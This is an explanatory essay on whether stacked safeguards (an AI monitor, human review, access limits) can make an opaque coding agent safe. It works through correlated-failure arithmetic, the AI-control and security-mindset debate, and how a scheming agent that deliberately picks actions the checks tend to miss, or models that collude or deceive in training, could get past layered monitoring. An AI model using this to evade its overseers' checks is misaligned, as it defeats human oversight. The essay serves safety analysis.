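# Can stacked safeguards make an AI system safe when nobody understands its components?

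## What is being asked, and the two main answers

Companies that build advanced AI systems use several safeguards to prevent harm. They train a model to behave well, run automated monitors over what it does, have people review some of its work, and limit what it can access. Each safeguard fails some of the time. The companies also don't understand the model well enough to predict what it will do in a situation nobody has tried. The question is whether several imperfect safeguards can make such a model safe, and whether anyone could know that they had.

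There are two main answers. The first, from computer security, is that a stack of safeguards will hide its own failures unless people understand at least one safeguard well enough to rely on it. The second, from proponents of AI control, is that a stack can cap the risk even from a model secretly working against its developers, as long as capable attackers have tested the stack and the developers have measured how often those attackers get through.

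### A coding agent behind three checks

Suppose a software company uses a coding agent, an AI system that writes, edits and runs programs over many steps with little supervision. The agent's ability to act makes it useful, but also means it could delete data, leak a password, or slip a flaw into a program that customers will later run. The company therefore uses three checks. An automated monitor, itself an AI model, reads each action the agent proposes and blocks the ones that look harmful. A human reviewer examines the agent's work before it goes into use. Access restrictions keep the agent away from files and machines that its task does not require. Suppose also that each check, working alone, misses 10% of harmful actions. The 10% is illustrative, and a real miss rate would depend on the check and on how hard the agent was trying to get past it.

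Each of the three checks is a layer, or safeguard, meant to stop a harmful action. Defence in depth means relying on several layers, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. The term comes from military strategy, and operators of nuclear reactors, chemical plants and airlines adopted the idea long before AI developers did.

The example is close to real practice. In 2026 the trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI runs an automated monitor over its internal coding agents and passes the alerts to human reviewers. Over five months the monitor had covered tens of millions of the agents' sessions. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, and many of those came from OpenAI's own red team. (A red team is a group of people or systems assigned to defeat safeguards so that the developers find the weaknesses before anyone else does.) OpenAI's monitor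 mostly detects actions after they happen, whereas the monitor in the example blocks them beforehand.

No real conversation set off an alert at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming. Scheming means that a model deliberately pretends to behave well while it pursues aims its developers would reject. The absence of alerts could mean that there was no scheming or that the monitor missed it. OpenAI also reported that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported to the company. This is some evidence that the monitor works, but it doesn't show whether the monitor caught problems that employees didn't notice.

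The missing element here is assurance, which means justified confidence that a system is safe. A system can happen to be safe without anyone having good reason to believe it is. A company could run its coding agent for a year without a known accident because the three checks are good, because the agent never attempted anything harmful, or because it attempted something harmful that nobody has discovered yet. These cases look the same from the outside for quite a long time.

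### Why nobody can explain the model

Engineers could in principle determine whether an ordinary program is safe by reading its code. A programmer wrote each instruction for a reason, and another programmer can work out what the instructions will do.

Nobody designs a large neural network, the kind of model inside a coding agent, part by part. The network consists of a huge number of simple connected units, and each connection has a strength, called a weight, which is a number. Developers choose a training procedure and a great deal of data, and the procedure sets the weights. The network produces an output, and an algorithm compares it with the training objective and adjusts the weights slightly to bring the next attempt closer. After enough repetitions the network can write software, but there is no design document that explains what any particular weight is for, because nobody decided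 that.

The finished model can be studied, but with difficulty. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, attributes this mainly to models having billions or trillions of these adjustable numbers and spreading information across many units at once. Researchers therefore struggle to isolate the part responsible for a given behaviour, and often cannot trace how a particular input led to a particular output. Interpretability techniques let researchers look inside a model, but they need major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them carelessly.

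An opaque component is one whose behaviour people can observe, but whose inner workings nobody can explain well enough to predict what it will do in new cases. The coding agent and the monitor are both opaque because both are neural networks, though this is easy to forget about the monitor when a diagram labels it "safety". The access restriction is ordinary software that applies written rules people can check, so it is not opaque. The human reviewer is harder to classify. Nobody can inspect a person's reasoning directly either, but some of the ways reviewers go wrong are familiar. Bengio and colleagues single out automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than it deserves.

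Opacity makes it harder to provide assurance that a system is safe. Bengio and colleagues point out that in mature safety-critical industries, a system often has to meet a numerical threshold for reliability. Computer scientists cannot yet offer a robust, quantified assurance that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. The 10% in the example is therefore harder to rely on than it looks. A tester can count how many harmful actions the monitor missed last month, but without some account of why it missed those and caught the others, the tester has little basis for predicting what it will miss next month, when the agent's tasks have changed.

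### How stacking became normal

Because developers cannot confirm that a model is safe by examining its internals, they have concentrated on putting safeguards around it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025) describes two lines of defence against a model that knowingly acts against its developers' intentions. It covers systems about as capable as the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Developers first try to train a model that has no such aims. They expect this training to fall short in some cases, so they also treat the model as a careful firm would treat an insider it has no grounds to trust, with monitoring, logs and limits on access. A monitoring system that uses little compute reads everything and sends suspicious or unclear cases to a more capable system that uses more.

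OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists defence in depth among the company's core principles and credits the approach to aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles. OpenAI says it aims to stack defences so that all of them would have to fail before a safety incident could occur. In July 2026 OpenAI described applying this approach after incidents with a model built to work on its own for long stretches. It paused the model's internal deployment and rebuilt the safety system around defence in depth, along with monitoring of where a whole sequence of actions is heading.

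By then the idea was close to official doctrine. Bengio and colleagues present it as a general answer to the weakness of individual safeguards and note that several developers' published safety frameworks refer to it. They illustrate it with the "Swiss cheese" diagram from accident research, in which every slice has holes but a stack of slices can still block the way through. They also compare it to infection control, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing each sometimes fail but together greatly reduce the risk. The comparison works as long as the failures are accidental. Their glossary defines the approach as multiple layers of *independent* safeguards. Independence matters because three checks that fail for unrelated reasons give far more protection than three that fail for the same reason, and a company could describe either set as three layers.

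The case for stacking is that a developer who rejected it would have to rely on a single safeguard, and each one has limits. Bengio and colleagues describe these limits for the checks in the coding example. Monitors can be unreliable, especially against attacks designed to make them fail. Human reviewers are often too slow for the decisions involved, and they are also prone to automation bias. Tight restrictions on access protect against unexpected actions, but they also stop an agent from doing jobs that require it to act directly on the world, so there is constant pressure to loosen them.

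Widespread adoption is evidence that developers find stacking safeguards sensible and had nothing better ready, but it doesn't show that the stack is good enough. Although Bengio and colleagues favour layering, they write that no combination of safeguards is perfectly reliable and that evidence on how well safeguards perform across real uses is limited.

### Where the trust should rest

The objection from computer security starts from a habit of thought that the security specialist Bruce Schneier calls the security mindset. In *The Security Mindset* (2008), he recalls opening a toy ant farm with a friend. The box held no ants, only a card to send in with an address so that the company could mail some. His friend was surprised that ants could come by mail, but Schneier was struck that the company would send live ants to anyone he named. He argues that engineers think about how to make a thing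 work, while security people think about how someone could make it fail. He suspects that this mindset is much harder to teach than any technical subject.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, asks for something more demanding. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2017, he says that imagining and blocking attacks is the easier half of the skill, and that defending against mistakes in one's own assumptions is the harder half. The defender should have a simple, solid story about why the system is secure, with as few assumptions as possible. That story should centre on one defence that is "supposed to just work", rather than the several weaker ones many designers settle for. Applied to the coding agent, his complaint would be that the company has three defences and no such story.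 It believes that the monitor and the reviewer will probably notice a problem and that the access limits will probably hold, but it cannot say why any of them must work. If the designers have misunderstood something about the agent, that mistake may well affect all three.

Proponents of AI control are equally suspicious of the model but respond differently. In *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood Research argue that developers should make sure their safeguards prevent unacceptable outcomes even if the model is scheming. They compare this to how a security-conscious firm, which cannot be certain that none of its employees has been bribed, limits the harm a few bribed employees could do. Good behaviour in tests cannot prove that a model is not scheming, because a schemer would also behave well in tests. It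 is easier to assess whether the model is able to beat a given set of safeguards, because a red team can attack the actual safeguards as a schemer would. On this view, the company does not need to understand how its coding agent works internally, but it does need a red team at least as good at getting past the safeguards as the agent would be, and an honest count of how often that team succeeds.

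Yudkowsky accepts extra layers of defence. The MIRI dialogue gives the example of a computer that checks passwords and is protected by a stack of defences. The first is to store only a scrambled form of each password, which the computer can test a guess against but cannot turn back into the original. The designers also protect the file in case the scrambling turns out to be breakable, and add a further measure for users who pick weak passwords. The speaker who stands in for Yudkowsky calls such fallbacks wise, provided that the added complexity does not make the whole system harder to understand or give an attacker more to work on. He objects to a stack made only of fallbacks.

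The control camp does not claim that its methods can contain every model. Greenblatt and Shlegeris write that their approach "won't work for arbitrarily powerful AIs". They intend it for the first models that could substantially reduce the risk from later ones, for instance by speeding up safety research, and they expect that beyond some point developers will need models that do not scheme in the first place. Shah and colleagues likewise say that their plan need not withstand arbitrarily capable systems, because they assume that general capabilities will not jump far ahead without a matching increase in computing power and research effort. That would leave time to notice when a safeguard is no longer adequate.

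So both sides want more than one safeguard, and neither thinks that adding checks is enough. They disagree about which part of the arrangement developers should rely on most. Shah and colleagues list both candidates among the arguments a developer might one day offer for a system's safety. The argument from supervision is that if the model produced something harmful, the developers would notice and step in before the harm was done, and red-team results support this claim. The argument from understanding is that people have analysed the model well enough to certify its outputs without checking every case. Shah and colleagues add that the field is currently far from being able to make the argument from understanding, and they call interpretability research "still quite nascent". This is a serious practical point in favour of control, since a developer with a model to release this year can hire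 a red team but cannot get an explanation of how the model works, but it does not show that red-team results are reliable enough to be the main evidence of safety.

Each side can claim to make fewer assumptions than the other. Redwood Research wants control tests to ignore theories about a model's internal structure, because those theories may be wrong and would then make the tests wrong too. Yudkowsky could hardly object to that motive, but the tests still depend on the assumption that the people attacking the safeguards are at least as resourceful as the model. If the company in the example wanted to let its agent act freely on a system where one bad action could not be undone, Yudkowsky would ask which of the three checks somebody can explain, and what that explanation takes for granted. Greenblatt and Shlegeris would ask who had attacked all three together, and how often they succeeded.

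## How failure rates combine when checks are stacked

Before anyone attacks the three checks together, a developer might guess how often all three would fail by multiplying their failure rates. The monitor in the coding example misses 10% of harmful actions. If the human reviewer misses 10% of what the monitor missed, and the access restrictions fail to stop 10% of what got past both, the stack misses 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one harmful action in 1,000. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) extends the calculation to ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. By this method, all ten would fail together once in ten billion cases, while a single technique with a 1% failure rate would fail once in a hundred.

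The multiplication is correct only if the checks are statistically independent, meaning one check's failure doesn't change the probability that the next will fail. Dung and Mai also give the opposite extreme, in which the ten techniques always fail on the same occasions. The stack then fails 10% of the time, and nine of the ten techniques add nothing. The failure rate of a real stack of ten could be anywhere between one in ten and one in ten billion.

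### A small shared blind spot

Now suppose the three layers share a tenth of their misses. Each layer still misses 10% of harmful actions, but 1% of all harmful actions get past every layer, perhaps because they involve a kind of flaw that nobody thought to look for. On the other 99%, the layers fail independently and each misses one action in eleven, so all three miss about 0.07% of the total by coincidence. Together with the shared 1%, the stack misses about 1.1% of harmful actions, roughly eleven times the 0.1% found by multiplying the three rates.

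A fourth layer of the same kind brings this down to 1.01%, but adding more layers can't bring it below 1%, because they all have the same blind spot. Halving the misses that are peculiar to each layer wouldn't help much either, since the total would still be a little over 1%. If the company halved the blind spot instead, the total would fall to about 0.6%.

Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that one fault or blind spot defeats several layers at once. They often describe it with the beta factor, the probability that when one channel of a system fails, the others have failed from the same cause. In the example it is 0.1. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, cites a study of redundant hardware that claimed to have data for values between 0.07 and 0.4, so 0.1 is near the favourable end. At 0.4, the coding company's stack would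 miss just over 4% of harmful actions. The same study considered a system that needs two of its three components to work and must fail less than once in 1,000 uses. Each component could fail 18 times in 1,000 uses if failures were independent, but only 5 times after allowing for common causes. These figures are for hardware, and the beta factor for AI monitors may well fall outside the range of 0.07 to 0.4.

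Littlewood is wary of treating the beta factor as a constant. Testing and repair may mostly remove the faults peculiar to one channel, so that shared faults make up a growing proportion of the rest. He found little hard evidence either way. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* models a similar trade-off, in which debugging makes each program more reliable but may also make the programs more alike. A company that tuned its monitor and trained its reviewers on the same list of past incidents could run into this problem. Each check would score better, but the company would have less reason to treat the checks as independent and multiply their failure rates.

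### Some actions are harder to judge than others

The blind-spot example divides harmful actions rather crudely into those that get past every layer and those on which the layers fail independently. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) gives a more general account, based on N-version programming. In this method, several teams separately write a program to do the same job, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Proponents hoped that teams working separately would make different mistakes.

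Their model starts from the difficulty of each case. Imagine everyone who might have written the program. For each possible input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of these people whose program would get it wrong. For the coding agent, imagine all the checks the company might have built with its usual methods, and let θ(x) be the proportion that would miss harmful action x. Almost any check would catch a command to delete the customer database, so θ is close to 0 for that action. θ might be close to 1 for inserting a subtle flaw that does damage only in combination with another program.

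Building two layers separately then amounts to drawing two at random from this population. For any one action the draws are independent, so the probability that both layers miss it is θ(x)². But nobody knows which action will come next, so the overall rate at which both miss is the average of θ² over all the harmful actions that occur. A standard identity splits that average into two parts:

probability that both miss = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

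Multiplying the failure rates gives the squared average but leaves out the variance, which measures how much difficulty differs from one action to another. The variance is positive unless every action is equally hard, so in every other case multiplication underestimates the combined failure rate.

The gap can be large. Suppose that 10% of harmful actions are hard to catch, and each layer misses 91% of those. The rest are easy, and each layer misses 1% of them. The average miss rate is 0.1 × 0.91 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.1, so a tester measuring any single layer would report the same 10% as before. But the variance of the miss rate across actions is 0.0729, so two layers together miss 0.1² + 0.0729 = 0.0829, or 8.3% of harmful actions, compared with the 1% we would get by multiplying the average rates. Three layers together miss about 7.5%, compared with 0.1% by multiplication.

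This happens because the monitor misses mostly hard actions. They account for 9.1 of the 10 percentage points in its miss rate, so an action that gets past the monitor has a 91% chance of being hard. The reviewer therefore misses 83% of the actions that arrive, despite being as good as before and having had no contact with the monitor.

The table gives the share of harmful actions that the whole stack misses as the company adds layers. Each layer misses 10% of them on its own.

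| Layers | Independent | A tenth of misses shared | Hard and easy actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% | 6.2% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.0% | 3.9% |

With a mix of hard and easy actions, the company would need 49 layers to reach the failure rate of one in 1,000 that three independent layers would give. This calculation assumes the agent isn't choosing actions to get past the checks. An agent looking for gaps could pick hard actions every time.

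Eckhardt and Lee warn against taking a low failure rate as a sign of independence. In one of their examples, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and the average program fails only twice in 10,000 uses. Getting the whole system's failure rate below one in a billion still takes seventeen versions, when five would be enough if failures were independent. In another example, the system's failure rate never drops below five in a million, however many versions vote, because at least half of all possible programs are wrong on some inputs. Adding versions can even make the system worse on such inputs by making a wrong majority more likely. By contrast, when any single layer can block an action, the failure rate has a permanent floor only if some actions are sure to get past every layer of that kind.

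*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out that the model makes a favourable assumption, which is that separate development has worked perfectly, so for any given input, one version's failure gives no clue about the other's. The versions still tend to fail together because some inputs are harder than others. In the paper's small example, the average program fails on 0.58% of demands, and a pair of programs both fail on 0.37%. Multiplying the individual failure rates would have predicted about 0.003%. The second program therefore removes a bit more than a third of the failures, which is a worthwhile improvement but far smaller than multiplication predicts.

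Littlewood and colleagues also explain why a developer can't work out the variance and correct for it. Estimating θ for even one input would take many separately developed programs for the same job, and a real project has two or three. They conclude that if two programs each fail once in 1,000, this doesn't justify claiming that the pair fails once in a million, and that developers have to measure the pair's failure rate directly.

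By their calculation, a tester needs to see about 4,600 demands in a row without a failure to be 99% confident that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. For one failure in 10,000, the tester needs to see about 46,000. To meet the one-in-1,000 target, the coding company would have to run about 4,600 harmful actions against the complete stack, and the stack would have to stop every one. Those actions would also have to be representative of what the agent might really do.

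### Making the layers differ on purpose

In Eckhardt and Lee's model all the layers come from one population, because everybody uses much the same methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if the developers deliberately use different ones. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty, θA and θB, and the variance in the formula gives way to a covariance:

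probability that both miss = (average of θA) × (average of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance is positive if actions that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the pair does better than independent layers would.

The monitor in the previous example misses 91% of a hard tenth of harmful actions and 1% of the rest. A second check could have the opposite weakness, missing 1% of the actions that are hard for the monitor and 11% of the rest. Each layer misses 10% on average, but both miss the same action only 0.1 × 0.91 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.11 = 0.0019, or 0.19%, of the time. Two independent layers with the same average would both miss 1% of harmful actions, and two layers like the monitor would both miss 8.3%. Even three layers like the monitor would miss about forty times as many harmful actions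 as the mismatched pair.

Littlewood thinks the covariance will probably not be negative in real systems. But he shows that, other things being equal, using one method twice is the worst case, so even some deliberate difference between the methods helps.

In the coding example, a monitor that reads programs and a restriction that blocks access to certain files work on different principles. The restriction may stop a harmful action that the monitor misses, because the action needs a file the agent can't open. But a subtle flaw in a program the agent is allowed to edit is hard for the monitor to detect, and the restriction won't block it. Whether the pair's combined failure rate is below 1% depends on which kind of harmful action is more common, and the company can't learn that from a diagram of its safeguards.

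Aircraft makers have weighed the same choice. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Airbus used diverse software on its A320, A330 and A340 as extra reassurance, but the case for certifying the aircraft didn't depend on it. Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 because keeping the versions separate would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. Boeing saw that communication as an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. This was a reasonable worry, since a mistaken requirement can reach every version no matter how differently the teams write them.

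### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Eckhardt and Lee had almost no data on how difficulty varies in real software, so they made up plausible distributions. Knight and Leveson published a direct test of independence in 1986, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They suspected that people who work separately on a hard problem tend to make the same mistakes. They also knew of an aircraft that had crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a redundant hardware system.

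They gave one specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. The program had to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students all used the same programming language and were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 randomly generated tests, because a common set might have filtered out the faults that the programs shared. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Each program produced 241 results per input, and a discrepancy in any of them counted as a failure.

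Every program was right more than 99% of the time, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Given their individual failure rates, independent programs would have shared a failure on only about 126 inputs. The difference was far too large to be chance, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence. The shared failures did not come from students taking the same classes, since the common faults that Knight and Leveson examined involved programs from both universities.

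Some of the shared faults were simple misunderstandings. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one student, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. The two researchers later explained, in a reply to their critics, that other joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated and were sometimes in quite different parts of the programs. This fits well with Eckhardt and Lee's account, in which a difficult input can make programs fail together even if the programmers made different mistakes.

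The experiment also gives some support to stacking. Littlewood and colleagues point out that people often cite the result as a reason to avoid diverse software, even though a majority vote among three of the programs was on average about ten times as reliable as a single program. In their reply, Knight and Leveson put the average failure rates at 0.0007 for one program and 0.00004 for three. Multiplying the individual rates would have predicted roughly 0.000001, which is tens of times lower than the actual rate for three.

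Some of the three-program systems were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs. A safety engineer has to vouch for one particular system, so knowing the average reliability is not enough. Still, every controlled experiment that Littlewood and colleagues knew of found that systems with several versions were more reliable on average than individual versions.

The result started a long and rather bad-tempered argument. The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students. Knight and Leveson quote them at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics objected that the programmers were students, that nobody had required them to follow a proper development method, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few for critical software. Avizienis wrote of "the pitfalls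 of premature preoccupation with numerical results". He and his colleagues also cited their own study, in which they removed 82 faults from six programs and found only one identical pair.

Knight and Leveson replied that because a voting system compares outputs, it matters whether programs fail on the same input, not whether they contain identical faults. The UCLA group had not published the failure rates needed to check this. Knight and Leveson also cited a NASA study of 20 programs that found dependent failures. The study used a development method close to the one the critics recommended, and one of the critics took part in it.

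This is one side's account of the quarrel, but it is persuasive on the central point. The critics conjectured that better methods would produce independent failures, but they had not tested this. The experiment doesn't rule out that better methods would reduce the dependence. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence failed for their particular problem, which was a small one. The longest program ran to about 1,000 lines. They said that other experiments would have to show whether the result extended to other software.

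### AI models that check other AI models

The programmers in that experiment had different educations and had never seen one another's work. Developers train AI models on overlapping collections of text, often with similar architectures and methods, so there is reason to expect models to share more errors than the programmers did.

Two papers from 2025 examined whether language models make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, by Goel and colleagues, measured how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. It found that a model acting as a judge gives higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble its own, and that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim and colleagues, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two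 models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed.

That last finding resembles Littlewood's worry about the beta factor. As models improve, the mistakes unique to each model may decline faster than the mistakes they share. If so, replacing a monitor with a better one would lower its miss rate, but its remaining misses might overlap more with the agent's own blind spots. The human reviewer could be affected too, because a reviewer who reads an AI-written summary of the agent's changes relies partly on the same kind of system as the monitor.

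Neither paper gives a number for the stack formula. The 60% describes only cases where both models are wrong, while a stack's miss rate depends on how often both are wrong. The models were also answering test questions or grading answers, which is fairly different from watching a coding agent for sabotage. I expect the direction of the effect to carry over, but its size might be quite different.

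The old experiment has become cheap to repeat. Writing N versions of a program used to cost around N times as much as writing one, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many versions again now that language models have cut the cost. In *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2026) points to a June 2026 paper that applies Knight and Leveson's missile specification to coding agents. The lower cost removes an old objection to the technique, but Eckhardt and Lee's result applies to these programs as much as to student programs, because ten programs from one model are all drawn from the same population.

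### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

The results above are for checks that somebody can run many times and score. No such record exists for techniques meant to stop a highly capable model from causing a catastrophe, so Dung and Mai tried to assess by argument how much their failures overlap. They took seven techniques for making models behave well and seven conditions under which such techniques might fail. For each pair, they asked whether the condition would give the technique a non-negligible chance of failing.

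Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models. One trains a model on human ratings of its answers, another uses ratings from a second AI model that follows written principles, and in a third a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. The other four are further from current practice:

- Debate, in which two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
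- Representation engineering, which finds patterns inside a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty and alters them.
- Iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker models, and developers train a stronger model on the combined results.
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.

The conditions include a model that learns to deceive early in training, models that collude with one another, and capabilities that advance very far or in sudden jumps. Judging a piece of work might also turn out to be about as hard as doing it, and good behaviour in training might not carry over to new situations. Another condition is emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model behave badly in many other areas. The last is that a technique is so expensive,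 or reduces performance so much, that developers don't use it.

Dung and Mai judge that the three cheap techniques share five of the seven weaknesses, all except cost and collusion. If a company used all three, any one of those five conditions could make them all fail together. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. In the paper's table, the only weakness they clearly share is that good behaviour may not carry over to new situations, and every technique except Scientist AI has that weakness. But Scientist AI and iterated amplification would be expensive, and Dung and Mai doubt that companies in a race would pay for them.

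These are the judgements of two researchers, who call their analysis exploratory and their lists incomplete. Some of the entries are debatable. For example, the paper's table lists iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but the text says it may be prone to both. The table also identifies shared weaknesses without giving probabilities. To calculate a failure rate, someone would need to know how likely each condition is and how often each technique fails under that condition, the same quantities that Eckhardt and Lee's formula requires.

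The analysis also leaves out monitoring and adversarial testing, so it doesn't directly cover the coding company's three checks, but it is relevant to the models they use. If the company trained both its agent and its monitor on human ratings, a condition that undermines such training could affect the agent's behaviour and the monitor's judgement at the same time.

Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in unusual circumstances to one that fails less often but in the same circumstances as everything else, and the arithmetic supports this. The earlier stack of three layers misses 7.5% of harmful actions because some actions are hard to catch. Adding a fourth layer of the same kind, with a 10% miss rate, lowers the total to 6.9%. Adding instead a layer that misses 30% of hard and easy actions alike lowers it to 2.3%. A company that ranked safeguards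 by their individual miss rates would reject this second option, since its rate is three times as high. Its advantage depends on doing as well on hard actions as on easy ones, and the company could find that out only by testing it on the actions that the other three layers had missed.

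## What changes when the model looks for the gaps

The calculations for stacked checks assumed that harmful actions occur independently of what the checks can catch. A scheming agent would prefer actions that the checks are bad at catching. The three similar layers each miss 91% of the hard actions and together let through 7.5% of all harmful actions. An agent that always picks a hard action gets past the same three layers 0.91 × 0.91 × 0.91 = 75% of the time.

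The table makes the same comparison for the other stacks in the coding example.

| Stack | Missed when actions arrive by chance | Missed when the agent picks the best gap |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent layers, all actions equally hard | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Three layers that share a tenth of their misses | 1.1% | 100% |
| Three similar layers, with hard and easy actions | 7.5% | 75% |
| Two layers with opposite weaknesses | 0.19% | 0.91% |

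An agent gains nothing by choosing its actions if all of them are equally hard to catch, and it gains the most when the layers share a blind spot. Deliberately making the layers different helps even more against an agent that chooses than against actions that arrive by chance. The mismatched pair misses about a fortieth as many actions as the three similar layers when actions arrive by chance, and about an eightieth as many when the agent chooses them.

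The figures in the last column are for an agent that can locate the gaps, but a real agent might locate them only roughly. Even an agent that picked a hard action half the time would get past the three similar layers in about 38% of its attempts.

### A googol of bad inputs

Yudkowsky's argument about security starts from this difference between chance and choice. In the MIRI dialogue, Coral, a security professional who speaks for him, asks Amber, a philanthropist, to imagine a system that takes in one kilobyte of data at a time. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10²⁴⁰⁰. Suppose that a googol of them, 10¹⁰⁰, make the system do something its designer never intended.

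A googol bad inputs would outnumber the atoms in the observable universe, but they would make up only one in every 10²³⁰⁰ possible inputs. If the system had received a billion random inputs per second since the Big Bang, it would have processed about 4 × 10²⁶, with around a 1 in 10²²⁷³ chance that any of them was bad. Random testing would therefore in practice never find a fault.

A search can succeed where random attempts fail because the searcher learns from each response, or works out from the design where the gap must be. A lock with ten dials has ten billion combinations, and a thief who tried them at random would need billions of attempts. If each dial clicks at the right digit, the thief needs at most a hundred attempts.

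Amber concludes that security is hard because the attacker may be cleverer than the programmer. Coral says this is almost right, but what matters is that something is systematically pushing the system towards unusual states. The rarity of inputs that make the system misbehave therefore offers little protection, though the attacker's cleverness wouldn't matter if there were no such inputs.

The googol is an invented figure, and nobody knows how many such inputs a real monitor has. Still, the example shows that if the agent looks for exceptions, the coding company can't learn much about how many there are from 4,600 test actions without a miss or from millions of uneventful sessions.

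### Four ways to protect a password

Coral's main example is a computer that has to check users' passwords. Somebody might read the file where it stores them, so a reasonably careful programmer might put the file in a specially protected part of the disk. The system is then secure only if nobody can read that part, and Coral gives two reasons to doubt this. The code that guards the file runs less often than other code, so it is more likely to contain unnoticed bugs. There may also be a way to get data off the disk without going through that code.

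Amber suggests encrypting the password file so that an attacker who reads it sees only gibberish. But the computer has to decrypt the file to check a password, so it must store the key somewhere, and the designers now have to assume that nobody can read the key instead of assuming that nobody can read the file. Coral says that this "just duplicates the problem at one remove". An attacker might also trick the computer into reconstructing every password.

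Amber points out that the attacker now has to steal two things instead of one. Coral asks why she would stop there, and suggests seven keys in seven hiding places. If an attacker had a 10% chance of finding each key, and the chances were independent, the attacker would find all seven once in ten million tries. But somebody who has read both the file and the first key has probably found a way to read the whole disk, which gives them the other six. This is a common-cause failure, and the extra keys may make it more likely, because each one needs its own code to hide it, and any of that code might contain the bug that exposes the disk. The design still depends on the assumption that some part of the disk is unreadable, and now also on the assumption that the hiding places fail separately.

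Coral's solution is to store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled form that the computer can check a guess against but can't reverse. There is then no key to steal, and the main argument for the system's security no longer depends on the file staying secret. It still depends on other assumptions, which would fail if the hash turned out to be breakable, a user chose "password" as a password, or an attacker read what the user typed while it was still in the computer's memory.

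Coral would break the remaining assumptions down into claims that somebody could check. She replaces "Nobody can guess the password", which only asserts that the defence works, with two claims: every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, making it as hard to guess as a random choice among 2⁵⁰ possibilities, and no attacker gets more than a trillion guesses. She bases the second claim on three smaller ones: the system refuses guesses less than a second apart, an attacker gives up within a month, and an attacker opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. Multiplying these limits gives about 0.8 trillion guesses against roughly 1,100 trillion possibilities, so the chance of guessing any one password is below one in 1,000.

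Some of these claims could be wrong, but the designers can see which facts their estimate depends on. The server receives only the finished password, for example, with no record of how the user came up with it, so the 50 bits are difficult to verify. The limit on guesses applies only to people who use the login page. Somebody who has stolen the file of hashes can test guesses on their own computer, which is a good reason to keep protecting the file as a fallback.

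The coding company could write a similar statement about its access restrictions, such as "the agent's machine holds no password for the customer database". It can't write one for the monitor, because the 10% miss rate is a measurement that nobody can break down into simpler facts about the network.

### Twenty amateur codes

Amber then asks whether more lines of defence would also mean more security. Coral answers by describing someone who doesn't understand cryptography but invents twenty codes and applies them one after another. He reasons that even if one code is breakable, they can't all be. Coral says the US National Security Agency would give the result to an intern, who would crack it in an afternoon. The same person invented all twenty codes, so whatever he doesn't know about code-breaking is likely to weaken every one of them.

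The intern is fictional, and an example like this can't show how often amateur stacks fail. Yudkowsky's *AI safety mindset* offers some real cases, including one quoted from Philip Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP. As a student, Zimmermann devised a code he thought no government could break, and years later he found the same scheme in introductory textbooks as a homework exercise. Zimmermann was capable, so his story is decent evidence that an inventor's confidence in a code is a very poor guide to its security.

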